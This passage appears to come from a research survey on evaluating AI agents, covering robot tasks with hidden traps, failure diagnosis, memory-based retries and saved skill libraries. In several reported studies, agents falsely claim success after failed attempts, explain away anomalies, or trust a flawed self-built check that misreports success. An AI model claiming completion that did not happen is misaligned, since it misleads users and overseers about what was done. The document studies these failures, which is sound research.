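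One failed run is also weak evidence of what an agent can do. An agent that orders the steps correctly 70% of the time still fails three first tries in ten. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. For example, a language model may be unable to answer a test about false beliefs in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to different answers show that it can tell them apart. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always means a missing ability. Attributing every failure to performance would be just as wrong, so that explanation also needs evidence.

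### Robot tasks in which the obvious plan fails

LEAF distinguishes slips from traps. A slip is a small error of execution, such as a missed grasp, and repeating the action often fixes it. A trap is a hidden cause of failure that repetition doesn't fix. Each of the 40 tasks contains at least one trap. In one task, the agent has to put two cubes into a box covered by a nearly invisible lid. In another, it has to stack four boxes, one of which is an empty carton that collapses under the others.

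The agents control a simulated robot arm using images from two cameras. Xie and colleagues made three instances of each task, 120 in total, and allowed up to three attempts at each. The instructions never mention the trap, and the agent learns whether it succeeded only after each attempt ends.

Xie and colleagues first ran two scripted policies, which are fixed programs for the arm, on every instance. One was written with knowledge of the hidden cause and completed the task, so the robot is physically able to do it. The other followed the standard plan without that knowledge, triggered the trap and failed. An agent in LEAF can therefore combine familiar steps sensibly, given what it knows, and still fail. However, an agent might be able to foresee the trap, for example by judging from the pictures that a thin card lying flat will be hard to pick up from above, or by prodding a box before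 dropping anything into it.

The six agents kept their full history between attempts:

| Agent | Clean success | First-try success | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 5.0% | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.3% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

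GPT-6 Astra had eight clean successes in 120 runs. Clean successes are almost bound to be rare on LEAF, because the standard plan fails on every instance. To succeed cleanly, an agent has to foresee the trap or happen to avoid it, and it must also make no slips. GPT-6 Astra kept hold of the object on 40% of its first grasps, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, but it repaired its own slips within the attempt twice as often.

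First-try success also depends heavily on the kind of trap:

| Kind of trap | Example | Instances | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper offset | The gripper always lands to one side of its target | 9 | 89% | 100% |
| Disturbed objects | Lifting a bottle knocks a box off the tray | 30 | 70% | 67% |
| Blocked strategy | A key turns only counterclockwise | 12 | 92% | 75% |
| Misleading shape | A clear lid covers a box | 15 | 20% | 20% |
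| Hidden physics | One of the boxes is an empty carton | 36 | 33% | 33% |
| Three traps in a chain | An offset gripper, a card too thin to pinch and an unbalanced tray | 18 | 28% | 22% |

The results in the last row give no sign that chaining traps caused extra failures, because the agents did about as well on chained tasks as their results on single traps predict. To predict an agent's score on a chained task, we can multiply its success rates on the three kinds of trap in that task. The average prediction over the six chained tasks is 22% for GPT-6 Astra and 20% for Opus 5.5, slightly below their actual scores. The comparison is rough because each agent had only 18 chained runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

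### Telling the agent what went wrong

Xie and colleagues then tested how much information an agent needed to recover from a failure. They chose eight single-trap tasks with misleading shapes or hidden physics, and used only instances the agent had failed on its first try. A fresh agent received the record of the failed attempt, some feedback and one retry. Each row of the table adds to the feedback in the row above, and the percentages combine two rounds of the experiment.

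| Feedback | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Plus the measured error, such as the distance from the target | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Plus the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Plus a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 improved most when they were told the hidden cause. For GPT-6 Astra, being told the measured error and being told the hidden cause each added about 21 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck for the strongest agents.

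The comparison between the third and fourth rows is the most informative about composition. An agent that knows the cause still has to build a plan from movements it can make, while an agent given the repair already has the plan. If building the plan were the main difficulty, the repair should have helped a lot. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 14 points, or four runs out of 28, and did not help the other two models. Xie and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed the repair too rigidly, though their scores dropped by only three runs and one run, respectively.

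Slips probably explain most of the failures that remained after the agent had both the cause and the repair. They were most common for Sonnet 5.5, which still failed 42% of the time and had kept hold of the object on only 30% of its first grasps.

In one run with the clear lid, Opus 5.5 built its own plan. It learned that cubes were stopping on a lid but got no instructions for dealing with it. It closed its empty gripper and lowered it slowly until the gripper touched the lid. It then used the measured height to position the gripper against the lid's edge, swept the lid onto the table and put the cubes in the box.

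The experiment is limited evidence about whether agents can combine familiar steps, for two reasons. Naming the cause can give away part of the plan, since an agent told about a lid will naturally think of removing it. Each task also had only one trap, so the new plans were fairly short, and an agent that did well on them might still struggle to combine ten steps.

"Missing information" is ambiguous, because the evidence was often available before the first attempt ended. In one run with the lid, the gripper kept stopping about two centimetres above the expected height. The agent presumably knew that clear lids exist and that a blocked movement means contact, but it didn't put these together. This report treats that as a failure of diagnosis, which adds a new fact, whereas composition concerns steps the agent can already perform. Someone could define composition more broadly to include both.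 But the two may need different remedies, since practice at ordering steps wouldn't obviously teach an agent to suspect a lid.

The agents often diagnosed their failures poorly. In 36 attempts at the task with the clear lid, no agent removed the lid without a hint. In another task, a card has one heavier end and tips off its shelf if that end comes out first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the heavy end out first again in 10 of 11 retries. In the feedback experiment, these two agents blamed a slip in 51% of the attempts where they missed the cause, and changed things like speed or force. In another 33%, they treated the anomaly as a normal part of the scene.

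### Retries with and without a record of the failure

If slips had caused most of the failures, an agent with no memory of its failed attempt should often have succeeded on a retry. Xie and colleagues checked this on the 102 instances in which the scene resets after a failure. GPT-6 Astra solved 45% of them on the first attempt. If every attempt at every instance had an independent 45% chance of success, three attempts would solve about 83%, but retries without memory raised the total to only 62%.

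The instances left to retry are harder than average, because a fresh agent is likely to try the same standard plan and run into the same trap. Two memory-free retries solved about three in ten of them, equivalent to a success rate of 17% per attempt.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86% when it retained its history across retries, about 24 percentage points more than with memory-free retries. Measured against the naive forecast of 83%, the gain would have appeared to be only 3 points. Opus 5.5 followed a similar pattern, solving 44% on the first try, 58% with memory-free retries and 79% with retained history.

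For Opus 5.5, Xie and colleagues also varied how much of the record the agent received. It had failed the first attempt on 57 of the resettable instances. Within two more attempts, it recovered on:

- 14 with no record;
- 22 with only the camera images;
- 29 with the images and the robot's reports of its position and status;
- 36 with the full history, including its earlier reasoning and commands.

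So facts from the failed attempt were useful even without the agent's own account of it. But the experiment can't show that a missing fact caused every failure that an agent later recovered from, because a record of the attempt can also help an agent find a better order for its steps.

### Steps that undo earlier steps

Agents in LEAF often undo their own work, and of the patterns found there, this one looks most like failed composition. In 13 tasks, Xie and colleagues logged each subgoal as the agent completed it and recorded whether a later action reversed it. For example, an agent puts three blocks on their marks, then opens a box whose lid falls back and sweeps them away. Opus 5.5 undid a completed step in 36% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 did so in about half. Agents restored all the lost progress in only 10% to 32% of those attempts.

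In these runs the agent has just shown that it can complete the step, so the problem is how one step affects another. Some planning programs of the early 1970s had a similar weakness because they pursued each subgoal separately.

Hidden causes still make failed first tries hard to interpret. In nine of the 13 tasks, the trap is a misleading shape or hidden physics, such as a short table leg that makes the table rock and the bottles fall over. An agent can't plan around that leg until it notices it. The other four tasks, including the one with the falling lid, are better tests of composition because the trouble comes from how the objects and the arm move around each other. Separate results for those four would be better evidence about composition than the combined figure.

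An agent's failure to redo a step that has been undone is easier to interpret. The agent knows how to put a block on its mark, and a new camera image would usually show that the block has moved. According to Xie and colleagues, agents mark a subgoal in their plan as done and seldom check it again.

Some first tries fail because the agent stops too soon. In two tasks, the one with the clear lid and one where clear end caps make a phone longer than it looks, agents claimed success at the end of 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Telling Opus 5.5 to check every goal condition raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%. Checking helps little if the agent doesn't suspect that the surface under the cube is a lid.

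False claims also occur outside LEAF. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 22 long robot tasks and found that they wrongly claimed success on between 24% and 39% of the subtasks they attempted.

Xie and colleagues turned their findings into a short set of written rules called LEAF-Lite. Under these rules, the agent must test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing anything irreversible, and recheck earlier subgoals after completing a new one. After a failure, it must write down the facts and change at least one important choice, such as which object to move first. It must not explain anomalies away. The rules don't mention any particular task or trap.

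| GPT-6.1-Sol | Without LEAF-Lite | With LEAF-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| First-try success | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Success within three attempts | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Undone subgoals restored | 25% | 60% |
| False claims of completion | 22% | 14% |
| Tokens per run | 5.0 million | 3.5 million |

The first-try gain is six instances out of 120, which could be due to chance, and the gain within three attempts is 18. Xie and colleagues wrote the rules after studying failures on these same tasks, so the effect may be smaller on other tasks.

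The increase in restored subgoals is relevant to the fourth premise. After GPT-6.1-Sol was given a page of general advice, which contained no new movements or facts about the scene, it restored subgoals that had been undone more than twice as often. Its earlier failures to restore them were therefore at least partly due to habit.

### The same steps with the facts visible or hidden

LEAF's traps are hidden by design, so its results can't show how often missing facts cause failures in general. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. It gave agents a puzzle box whose lid they could open only by sliding several bolts in the right order. In some runs the agent could see which bolts blocked which, while in others a cover hid this and the agent had to find out by trying.

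| Agent | Bolts visible | Bolts covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 60% |
| Opus 5.5 | 94% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 35% |

Opus 5.5 could evidently combine the steps when it could see how they depended on each other. Someone who saw only its 37% success rate with the cover might have concluded that it couldn't. GPT-6 Astra was just as successful with the cover as without it, though it needed 120 decisions on average instead of 85.

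Liu and colleagues also tested separate skills, such as picking up an object or turning a cube, and gave the agents any information that the full task would have hidden. Three agents succeeded in 72% to 81% of these tests. On the ten full tasks, the same agents succeeded in only 12% to 23% of runs.

Errors in the individual skills can't explain all of that drop. In one task, the agent has to find two or three objects around a kitchen and put them on a tray. In the full tasks, GPT-6 Astra opened 90% of the storage compartments it tried to open and took out 79% of the objects it tried to grasp. In the separate tests, it placed 95% of objects correctly. Multiplying these rates predicts success about 46% of the time with two objects and 31% with three, but it failed all 50 runs.

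Agents in RoboQuest failed most often because they didn't search thoroughly. Liu and colleagues attribute 38% to 41% of failures to evidence that the agent never obtained, often because it didn't open a drawer or cabinet it had seen several times. Failed actions account for another 19% to 23%, and accidental disturbances for 7% to 13%. In the remaining 25% to 34%, the agent had seen the evidence but acted against it or did nothing with it. These could include failures to combine what the agent knew, as well as misread labels and forgotten objects.

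Missing facts matter outside robotics too. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, asked four models to make plans such as delivery routes and staff schedules. When a simulated operator held some of the facts, between 58% and 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out. When the models had all the facts from the start, this fell to between 5% and 28%. The models could have asked for the missing facts, but they were only slightly more likely to uncover one that changed the best plan than one that didn't. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, missing or unassembled information was the most common problem, at 30.2%, while execution errors made up 2.0%. But an agent that has all the information it needs and doesn't put it together may well be failing at composition.

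### Failures that remain when the agent knows the rules

Agents sometimes fail even when they know the relevant facts. *ICLWorld* (2026) asked agents about a task's rule before they acted on it. In 53% to 69% of cases, the agent identified the rule correctly and then failed the task. Ignorance of the rule can't explain these failures, but the agent could have planned badly or made a mistake while carrying out the task.

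Stronger evidence of failed composition comes from puzzle games in which the agent can see the whole board. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play six such games with mouse actions. In some of the games, a legal move that looks like progress can use up a space that later moves need. The level is then unsolvable, though the agent only gets stuck several moves later. GPT-6 Astra completed 91.7% of its objectives, but none of the agents completed the hard version of a game about unscrewing bolts, which a human player did complete.

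Telling the agents the rules improved their knowledge of the rules far more than their success. When the researchers told agents that a board was lost, the agents restarted, but most then played into another dead end. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge a move by its visible progress instead of by the options it leaves open. Every move was familiar and legal, so the difficulty was choosing a sequence that worked. The scores allow restarts within an hour, so a failure to combine known moves can also persist through repeated attempts.

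RoboARCade shows that agents often fail by carrying out a good approach imprecisely. Sharma and colleagues classified each failed subtask by the first thing that went wrong. Agents failed only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks because they misunderstood the scene. With its best interface, GPT-6 Astra failed about 20% of subtasks because it chose a poor approach and another 20% because of imprecise execution. The weaker GPT-5.6 Sol failed 46% because of poor approaches and 29% because of imprecise execution. Choosing a poor approach to a single grasp isn't necessarily a failure to combine steps, so we can't tell from these percentages how often the agents failed to combine what they knew.

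### A test that separates the causes

A cleaner test would establish the first three premises before scoring the whole task. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *ATOM-Bench* with robot policies, which are neural networks that control a robot directly. They trained each policy on 15 basic tasks, then tested it on those tasks and on new combinations. The best policy, Pi0.5, averaged 83.3% on the relevant parts with one of the robots, counting partial credit. On the combinations, it averaged 30.4% with partial credit and fully completed only 15.8%.

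Wu and colleagues measure how much of the failure weak parts leave unexplained. If $A$ is the average score on the parts and $C$ the score on the combination, both with partial credit, their compositional failure share is

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\max(0,\,A-C)}{1-C}.$$

This measure can exaggerate failures of composition, because it makes no allowance for multiplication. Imagine a task with four steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time, and suppose a failed step ends the run. The average partial credit will be 59% even if combining the steps makes none of them harder. The formula then gives

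$$\frac{0.80-0.59}{1-0.59} \approx 0.51,$$

and so blames composition for half of the failure. Multiplication alone is unlikely to explain Pi0.5's result, though. With 83% success per step, a task would need about 15 such steps to bring the average partial credit down to 30%.

For an agent built on a language model, a better test could work like this:

1. State every relevant rule and fact in the instructions, without giving the order of the steps. Ask the agent about them before it acts, as ICLWorld does, to check that it has understood.
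2. Test each step alone, from the states in which it will occur in the full task. For the chest and the river, this includes boarding the raft with a key in hand. If an agent succeeds 60 times out of 60, its success rate on that step is very likely above 95%.
3. Give some fresh agents the full task with the correct order written out. Their failures show how often agents slip even with a good plan.
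4. Give other fresh agents the same task without the order, and score their first tries. Record clean success as well, to show how many of them had to repair a mistake.

If agents succeed 90% of the time when given the order of the steps and 55% without it, having to work out the combination lowers their success rate by about 35 percentage points. If the rate with the order is instead 60%, carrying out the steps is the larger problem. Testing many fresh agents with several wordings of the instructions would reduce the effect of any one bad run or awkward prompt.

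The runs with the order written out are necessary because an agent can fail even with a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given plans written by people completed only 36.4% of their tasks. The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues similarly isolates execution.

*Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) recommends choosing steps that are easy on their own, with each later stage depending on an earlier one. It also recommends training each skill on separate data, so that the agent is less likely to have already practised the combination.

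Testing a part alone can also underestimate how well an agent can do it. In RoboQuest, agents opened 30% to 60% of drawers and cabinets in the separate tests, but 75% to 90% of those they tried in the full tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents had become used to the controls by then. Letting agents practice with the controls before each separate test would make the comparison fairer.

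LEAF's six chained tasks would suit this design well. Researchers could give one group of fresh agents all three hidden causes in advance, and give a second group the causes plus a working order of steps. If the first group failed much more often, that would be direct evidence that the agents have trouble combining what they know.

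## Do later attempts succeed because the agent learned, or because it had more chances?

An agent's eventual success rate usually rises with more attempts even if it learns nothing, so the rise alone isn't evidence of learning. In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano kept notes on its failures and had up to six attempts at each of 640 small web tasks. It solved 62% on the first attempt and 86% by the sixth. An agent that started from the same first attempts but retried without notes reached 82.5%, so the notes account for only about 3 of the 24 points gained.

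In other experiments learning accounts for more of the rise, and in a few the notes seem to do harm. Measuring the effect of learning requires a comparison group that differs only in memory. VRL-Bench, Bai and colleagues' test harness, records one first attempt at each task and gives it to every method, because a group that happened to start with more successes would tend to stay ahead. Every method then gets the same number of further attempts, with the same limit on actions. One group retries without memory, which shows how much the extra attempts help by themselves.

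Another approach is to measure success per attempt, which extra attempts can't raise. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) also compares this measure, averaged over four attempts, because two runs with identical memory differed by 5.7 percentage points in the share of tasks solved within the budget. On 56 tasks for which the agent had saved a skill, the average rose from 17.4% to 21.9%. Success per attempt rose on 14 of the tasks and fell on seven, a split that could be due to chance.

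### Reflexion and its retries

Bai and colleagues started from the method in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). After a failed attempt, a language model reads the record and writes a short account of what went wrong. The environment then resets, and the agent sees its last few accounts when it tries again, but the model itself doesn't change.

In one household task in ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Both were on the first desk. The agent took the mug, walked to the second desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote a note that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should start there, and its second attempt succeeded.

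Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with retries without notes. With up to 12 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks, an agent built on GPT-3 solved 130 when it kept notes, but stopped improving after six or seven attempts when it didn't. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the agent without notes retried the questions it had failed and solved none of them.

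Plain retries added almost nothing in those results, but they helped more when Bai and colleagues returned to HotPotQA with GPT-4o-mini. Over five attempts, retries without memory raised success from 36% to 50%. The value of another chance appears to depend on the agent and the set-up, so each experiment needs its own control.

### Three memory methods against plain retries

VRL-Bench's main experiment tested three models, none at the frontier, on 64 types of small web task from MiniWoB, with ten cases each, and 100 shopping goals from WebShop, a simulated shop. Besides Reflexion, Bai and colleagues tested versions of two newer methods. DC-Cu rewrites a single sheet of advice after each failure, and ACE adds entries to a playbook without deleting old ones. Both methods originally carried lessons from one task to the next, but these versions could learn only from failures within the current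 case, so the results may not apply to the originals.

The table gives the percentage of cases solved. The last row is a method that Bai and colleagues designed after seeing the other results.

| Method | MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, shared by all | 75.5 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 39 | 28 | 33 |
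| Six attempts, no memory | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Six attempts, Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Six attempts, DC-Cu | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| Six attempts, ACE | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
| Six attempts, VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

Reflexion, DC-Cu and ACE each did better than memory-free retries in some settings and worse in others. On WebShop, Reflexion gained 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano but lost 4 with GLM-4.7-FlashX. ACE did better than memory-free retries in five of the six settings and 5 points worse in the other.

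The evidence that notes can help is stronger than the evidence that they can hurt. Of the 18 comparisons between these three methods and plain retries, six have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. Four of those are gains, and the two losses are both for DC-Cu with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Chance alone would be likely to produce about one such result in 18 comparisons. Only two differences remain clear after applying Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to the paper's significance tests. Both are gains on WebShop, one for Reflexion with GPT-5.4 nano and the other for ACE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reflexion's 4-point loss could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −12 to +4.

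Agents given the same number of attempts can also use different numbers of tokens and actions. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, the agent with notes (Reflexion) used about 78,500 tokens per goal, while the agent without notes used about 21,700. The agent with notes also averaged about six actions per attempt, compared with fewer than four for the other agent. Its 16-point gain may therefore come partly from longer searches within each attempt. With the same number of tokens, the agent without notes could have made many more attempts.

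### When a lesson gets in the way

To find out why notes don't always help, Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw them. The agent wrote a reflection after each failure, but before each new attempt the harness hid its reflections with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. They compared these schedules with one that always showed the reflections and one that used no memory. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, and all the schedules shared the same first attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each attempt at the two extremes.

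| Tasks | Reflections | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Always shown | 36 | 43 | 46 | 48 | 49 | – |
| HotPotQA | None | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 | – |
| ALFWorld | Always shown | 56.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| ALFWorld | None | 56.7 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 74.6 |

On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections led on attempts two to four but finished one question behind. A difference of one question in 100 means little, so reflections probably gave no lasting advantage there. On ALFWorld, reflections helped a lot at first but then stopped helping, and plain retries nearly caught up. The best final score on ALFWorld, 81.3%, came from hiding the reflections a quarter of the time. That agent's lead over the agent with no memory at the sixth attempt could also be chance, but its lead averaged 7.1 points across all six attempts, with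 an interval that excludes zero.

The schedules also solved different tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without memory missed, and missed 13 that the agent without memory solved. All five schedules started from the same 58 failed first attempts. The best single schedule solved 33 of those tasks, and together the five solved 49. Some of that variety would appear even if the schedules were equally good, because five runs of a single schedule would also solve somewhat different tasks.

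Reflections made the agent less likely to repeat a failed attempt. On ALFWorld, it exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 11% of later attempts when it could see its reflections, and in 38% when it couldn't. No exact repeat succeeded. Most attempts that changed the sequence also failed, with only about 20% succeeding on ALFWorld and 6% on HotPotQA.

This suggests a trade-off between using a lesson and exploring other possibilities. A correct lesson makes every later attempt better. A wrong one can tie all the remaining attempts to the same mistake, while an agent with no lesson might stumble on the right plan. Suppose a lesson is right with probability $r$ and then gives each retry a success rate of $a$, while a wrong lesson makes every retry fail. Without a lesson, each retry succeeds with probability $p$. After $m$ retries, the chances of having succeeded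 are

$$r\,[1-(1-a)^m] \quad\text{with the lesson, and}\quad 1-(1-p)^m \quad\text{without it.}$$

With invented values of $r=0.5$, $a=0.6$ and $p=0.15$, the lesson doubles the chance of success on the first retry, from 15% to 30%. The chance of having succeeded within four retries is 49% with the lesson and 48% without it, and within five it is 49% and 56%. The agent with the lesson can never exceed 50%, because half the time it is following bad advice. The lesson would therefore look helpful in an experiment that stopped after two retries and harmful in one that allowed ten.

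### A scheduler for the remaining attempts

Bai and colleagues designed VEX² to manage this trade-off. After each failed attempt, a language model receives the task, the rules of the environment, the record of the failures so far and the number of attempts left. It then does three things in a single response:

1. It writes a tree of different plans that might work, based on what the failures revealed.
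2. It divides the remaining attempts among those plans, giving none to plans that aren't worth trying.
3. It writes guidance for the next attempt.

The agent sees the whole response and starts over. If it fails, the model makes a new division with one fewer attempt. The division is only advice, and the harness doesn't enforce it.

In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a foundation in the shade MN4. It bought one in that shade, but the purchase failed. VEX² kept the shade and treated the choice of product as the possible mistake. It assigned three of the five remaining attempts to a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the first product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded. With Reflexion, the agent switched products once without choosing the shade, then bought the original product again in all four remaining attempts.

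VEX² beat memory-free retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 points on WebShop. The gains with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano are clear, but those with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. Scheduling doesn't always improve on simple reflections. With GPT-5.4 nano, VEX² was about one point ahead of Reflexion on each set of tasks, well within the uncertainty. VEX² also used more than twice as many tokens as memory-free retries in five of the six settings.

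### Fewer attempts on average, but not faster success

VRL-Bench also reports the average number of attempts an agent needs to solve a task. An unsolved task has no such number, so Bai and colleagues count it as seven, one more than the limit. They call the result a censored average. If $S_t$ is the share of tasks solved by attempt $t$, it equals

$$7-\sum_{t=1}^{6} S_t.$$

The average number of attempts per goal may fall simply because an agent solves more goals, even if it doesn't learn faster. On WebShop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average was 4.41 for plain retries and 3.76 for VEX², with each unsolved goal counted as seven attempts. VEX² solved every goal that plain retries solved and 16 more, which took it three attempts on average. Counting those 16 goals as three instead of seven lowers the average over all 100 goals by 0.64, out of a total improvement of 0.65. On the goals that both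 methods solved, VEX² used only one fewer attempt in total.

The censored average can improve even when an agent needs more attempts on the cases that both methods solve. On MiniWoB with GLM-4.7-FlashX, VEX² needed 18 more attempts in total than the other method on the 513 cases that both methods solved. Its censored average still fell slightly because it solved more of the remaining cases. Testing whether an agent succeeds sooner therefore requires a separate comparison on the cases that both methods solve.

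### One long session or three short ones

An agent that keeps its history and continues one effort also uses time that it could spend on several fresh starts. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using agents that write programs to control robots. An agent writes a program, runs it in simulation, looks at what went wrong and revises it. When its time is up, a separate judge tests the final program from ten starting positions that the agent has never seen.

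One group had a single long session on each task. Another had three fresh sessions of a third the length, and kept the program that scored best on a set of validation positions. A third group had the long session plus a library of code and notes saved from earlier tasks. An agent with a library can beat the best of three for two different reasons, which the design separates:

$$\text{library} - \text{best of three} = (\text{long session} - \text{best of three}) + (\text{library} - \text{long session}).$$

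These are the results for RoboLab, the hardest of the five groups of simulated tasks, where the long session lasted two hours:

| Model | Median time to first success | Best of three short sessions | One long session | Change from adding a library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 min | 57.1% | 61.9% | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21 min | 48.5% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| Kimi-k3 | 88 min | 6.4% | 30.1% | +21.8 |
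| Gemini-3.6-flash | 36 min | 21.1% | 18.3% | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 59 min | 14.8% | 23.1% | +4.1 (first 58 tasks only) |

The long session did better than three short ones when a model typically needed more than 40 minutes, the length of a short session, to reach its first success. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash needed less time and did slightly better with three short sessions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the time to first success matters more than the difficulty of the task by itself. The rule isn't exact, because when results are averaged over all five groups of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol typically succeeded within a short session but still gained 2.9 points from the long one.

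Longer sessions can also score higher for reasons other than learning from mistakes. Kimi-k3 submitted a program in 68% of its two-hour sessions but in only 10% of its 40-minute ones, so most of its short sessions scored nothing because it hadn't finished. It may have needed the extra time just to write the program. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 tasks on which agents can work for at least 12 hours, also found that continuous work outperforms independent restarts.

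### What a library of skills adds

The library helped most where a model did moderately well without it. Across 25 combinations of model and task group, it added 12.0 points on average where the model scored between 30% and 80% without the library. The average gain was 3.0 points where the model scored below 30%, and 0.9 points where it scored above 80% and had little room to improve.

A good skill can make a large difference. In one RoboLab task, Kimi-k3 had to put a banana and a Rubik's cube in a bowl. Without a skill library, its program turned the gripper the wrong way, so the fingers landed on top of the banana and all ten tests failed. With the library, it reused a routine from an earlier banana task that finds the fruit's long axis and pinches across it, and all ten tests succeeded.

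Luck can make a library look more useful than it is. Wang and colleagues took 276 model-task pairs in which the model had scored zero in two runs without a library. A further run scored above zero in 32.5% of these pairs with the library and in 22.5% without it. More than two thirds of the improvements seen with the library could therefore have come from running the agent again, which leaves a benefit of about 10 percentage points.

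Weak models often gain little because they don't use what they have saved. DeepSeek-v4-flash used library code in only 20% of its RoboLab programs. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with saved instructions for software and office tasks. Qwen3-32B, one of the weakest models tested, opened a saved skill in 25% of its runs on the SkillsBench benchmark, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Qwen3-32B opened a skill, it followed the instructions only 14% of the time.

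Lin and colleagues also found the largest gains among models with middling starting scores on two of their three benchmarks. On a set of real software bugs, Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3 points, while a weaker model gained 4.4 and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. On SkillsBench, however, the largest gain went to Claude Haiku 4.5, which started at 5.8%, so a middling score doesn't reliably predict which models will benefit. Their measure also uses the best of three gains for each model, so some of the gains may be partly luck.

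### Wrong beliefs that the agent saves

An agent can carry a mistake into every later task. In one part of SEAR, agents practised without a judge and had to build their own checks for success. An agent using Opus 5 tested its check on 16 runs. In the three failed runs, the object had not moved, so the agent never tested the check on a failure in which the object moved but ended up in the wrong place. The check later reported success in 699 runs, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent stopped when the check reported success, so it ended 637 runs without trying another grasp. It also saved the verdict as a fact for later sessions. Its final score was 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without that check scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

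The contents of the library can matter more than whether the agent has one. GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab without a library and 42.4% with its own, which held mostly recipes for locating objects and few checks on its grasp. It scored 60.6% with the library that Opus 5 had written, so it could make good use of saved experience even though its own library didn't help.

Agents also turned single incidents into permanent rules. When Wang and colleagues tried the programs on a real robot, 116 tests ended in full or partial failure. In 87 of them, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 had decided that the arm could reach only 49 centimetres, but tilting the gripper slightly would have extended its reach to 56. As in the trade-off above, a wrong lesson does harm, but here it affects every later use of the program because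 nothing in the process tests it again.

### Which failures are worth remembering?

Memory gave mixed results in VRL-Bench, but in LEAF, a set of robot tasks with hidden causes, retaining history beat memory-free retries by 11 to 25 points for all four agents whose gains Xie and colleagues report. In LEAF, 20% of the instances with a single trap were solved only with history and 1% only without it. On ALFWorld, with reflections always shown, the figures were 11% and 10%. An imbalance as large as LEAF's probably means that the memory contains something useful, while a nearly even split like ALFWorld's may only reflect luck.

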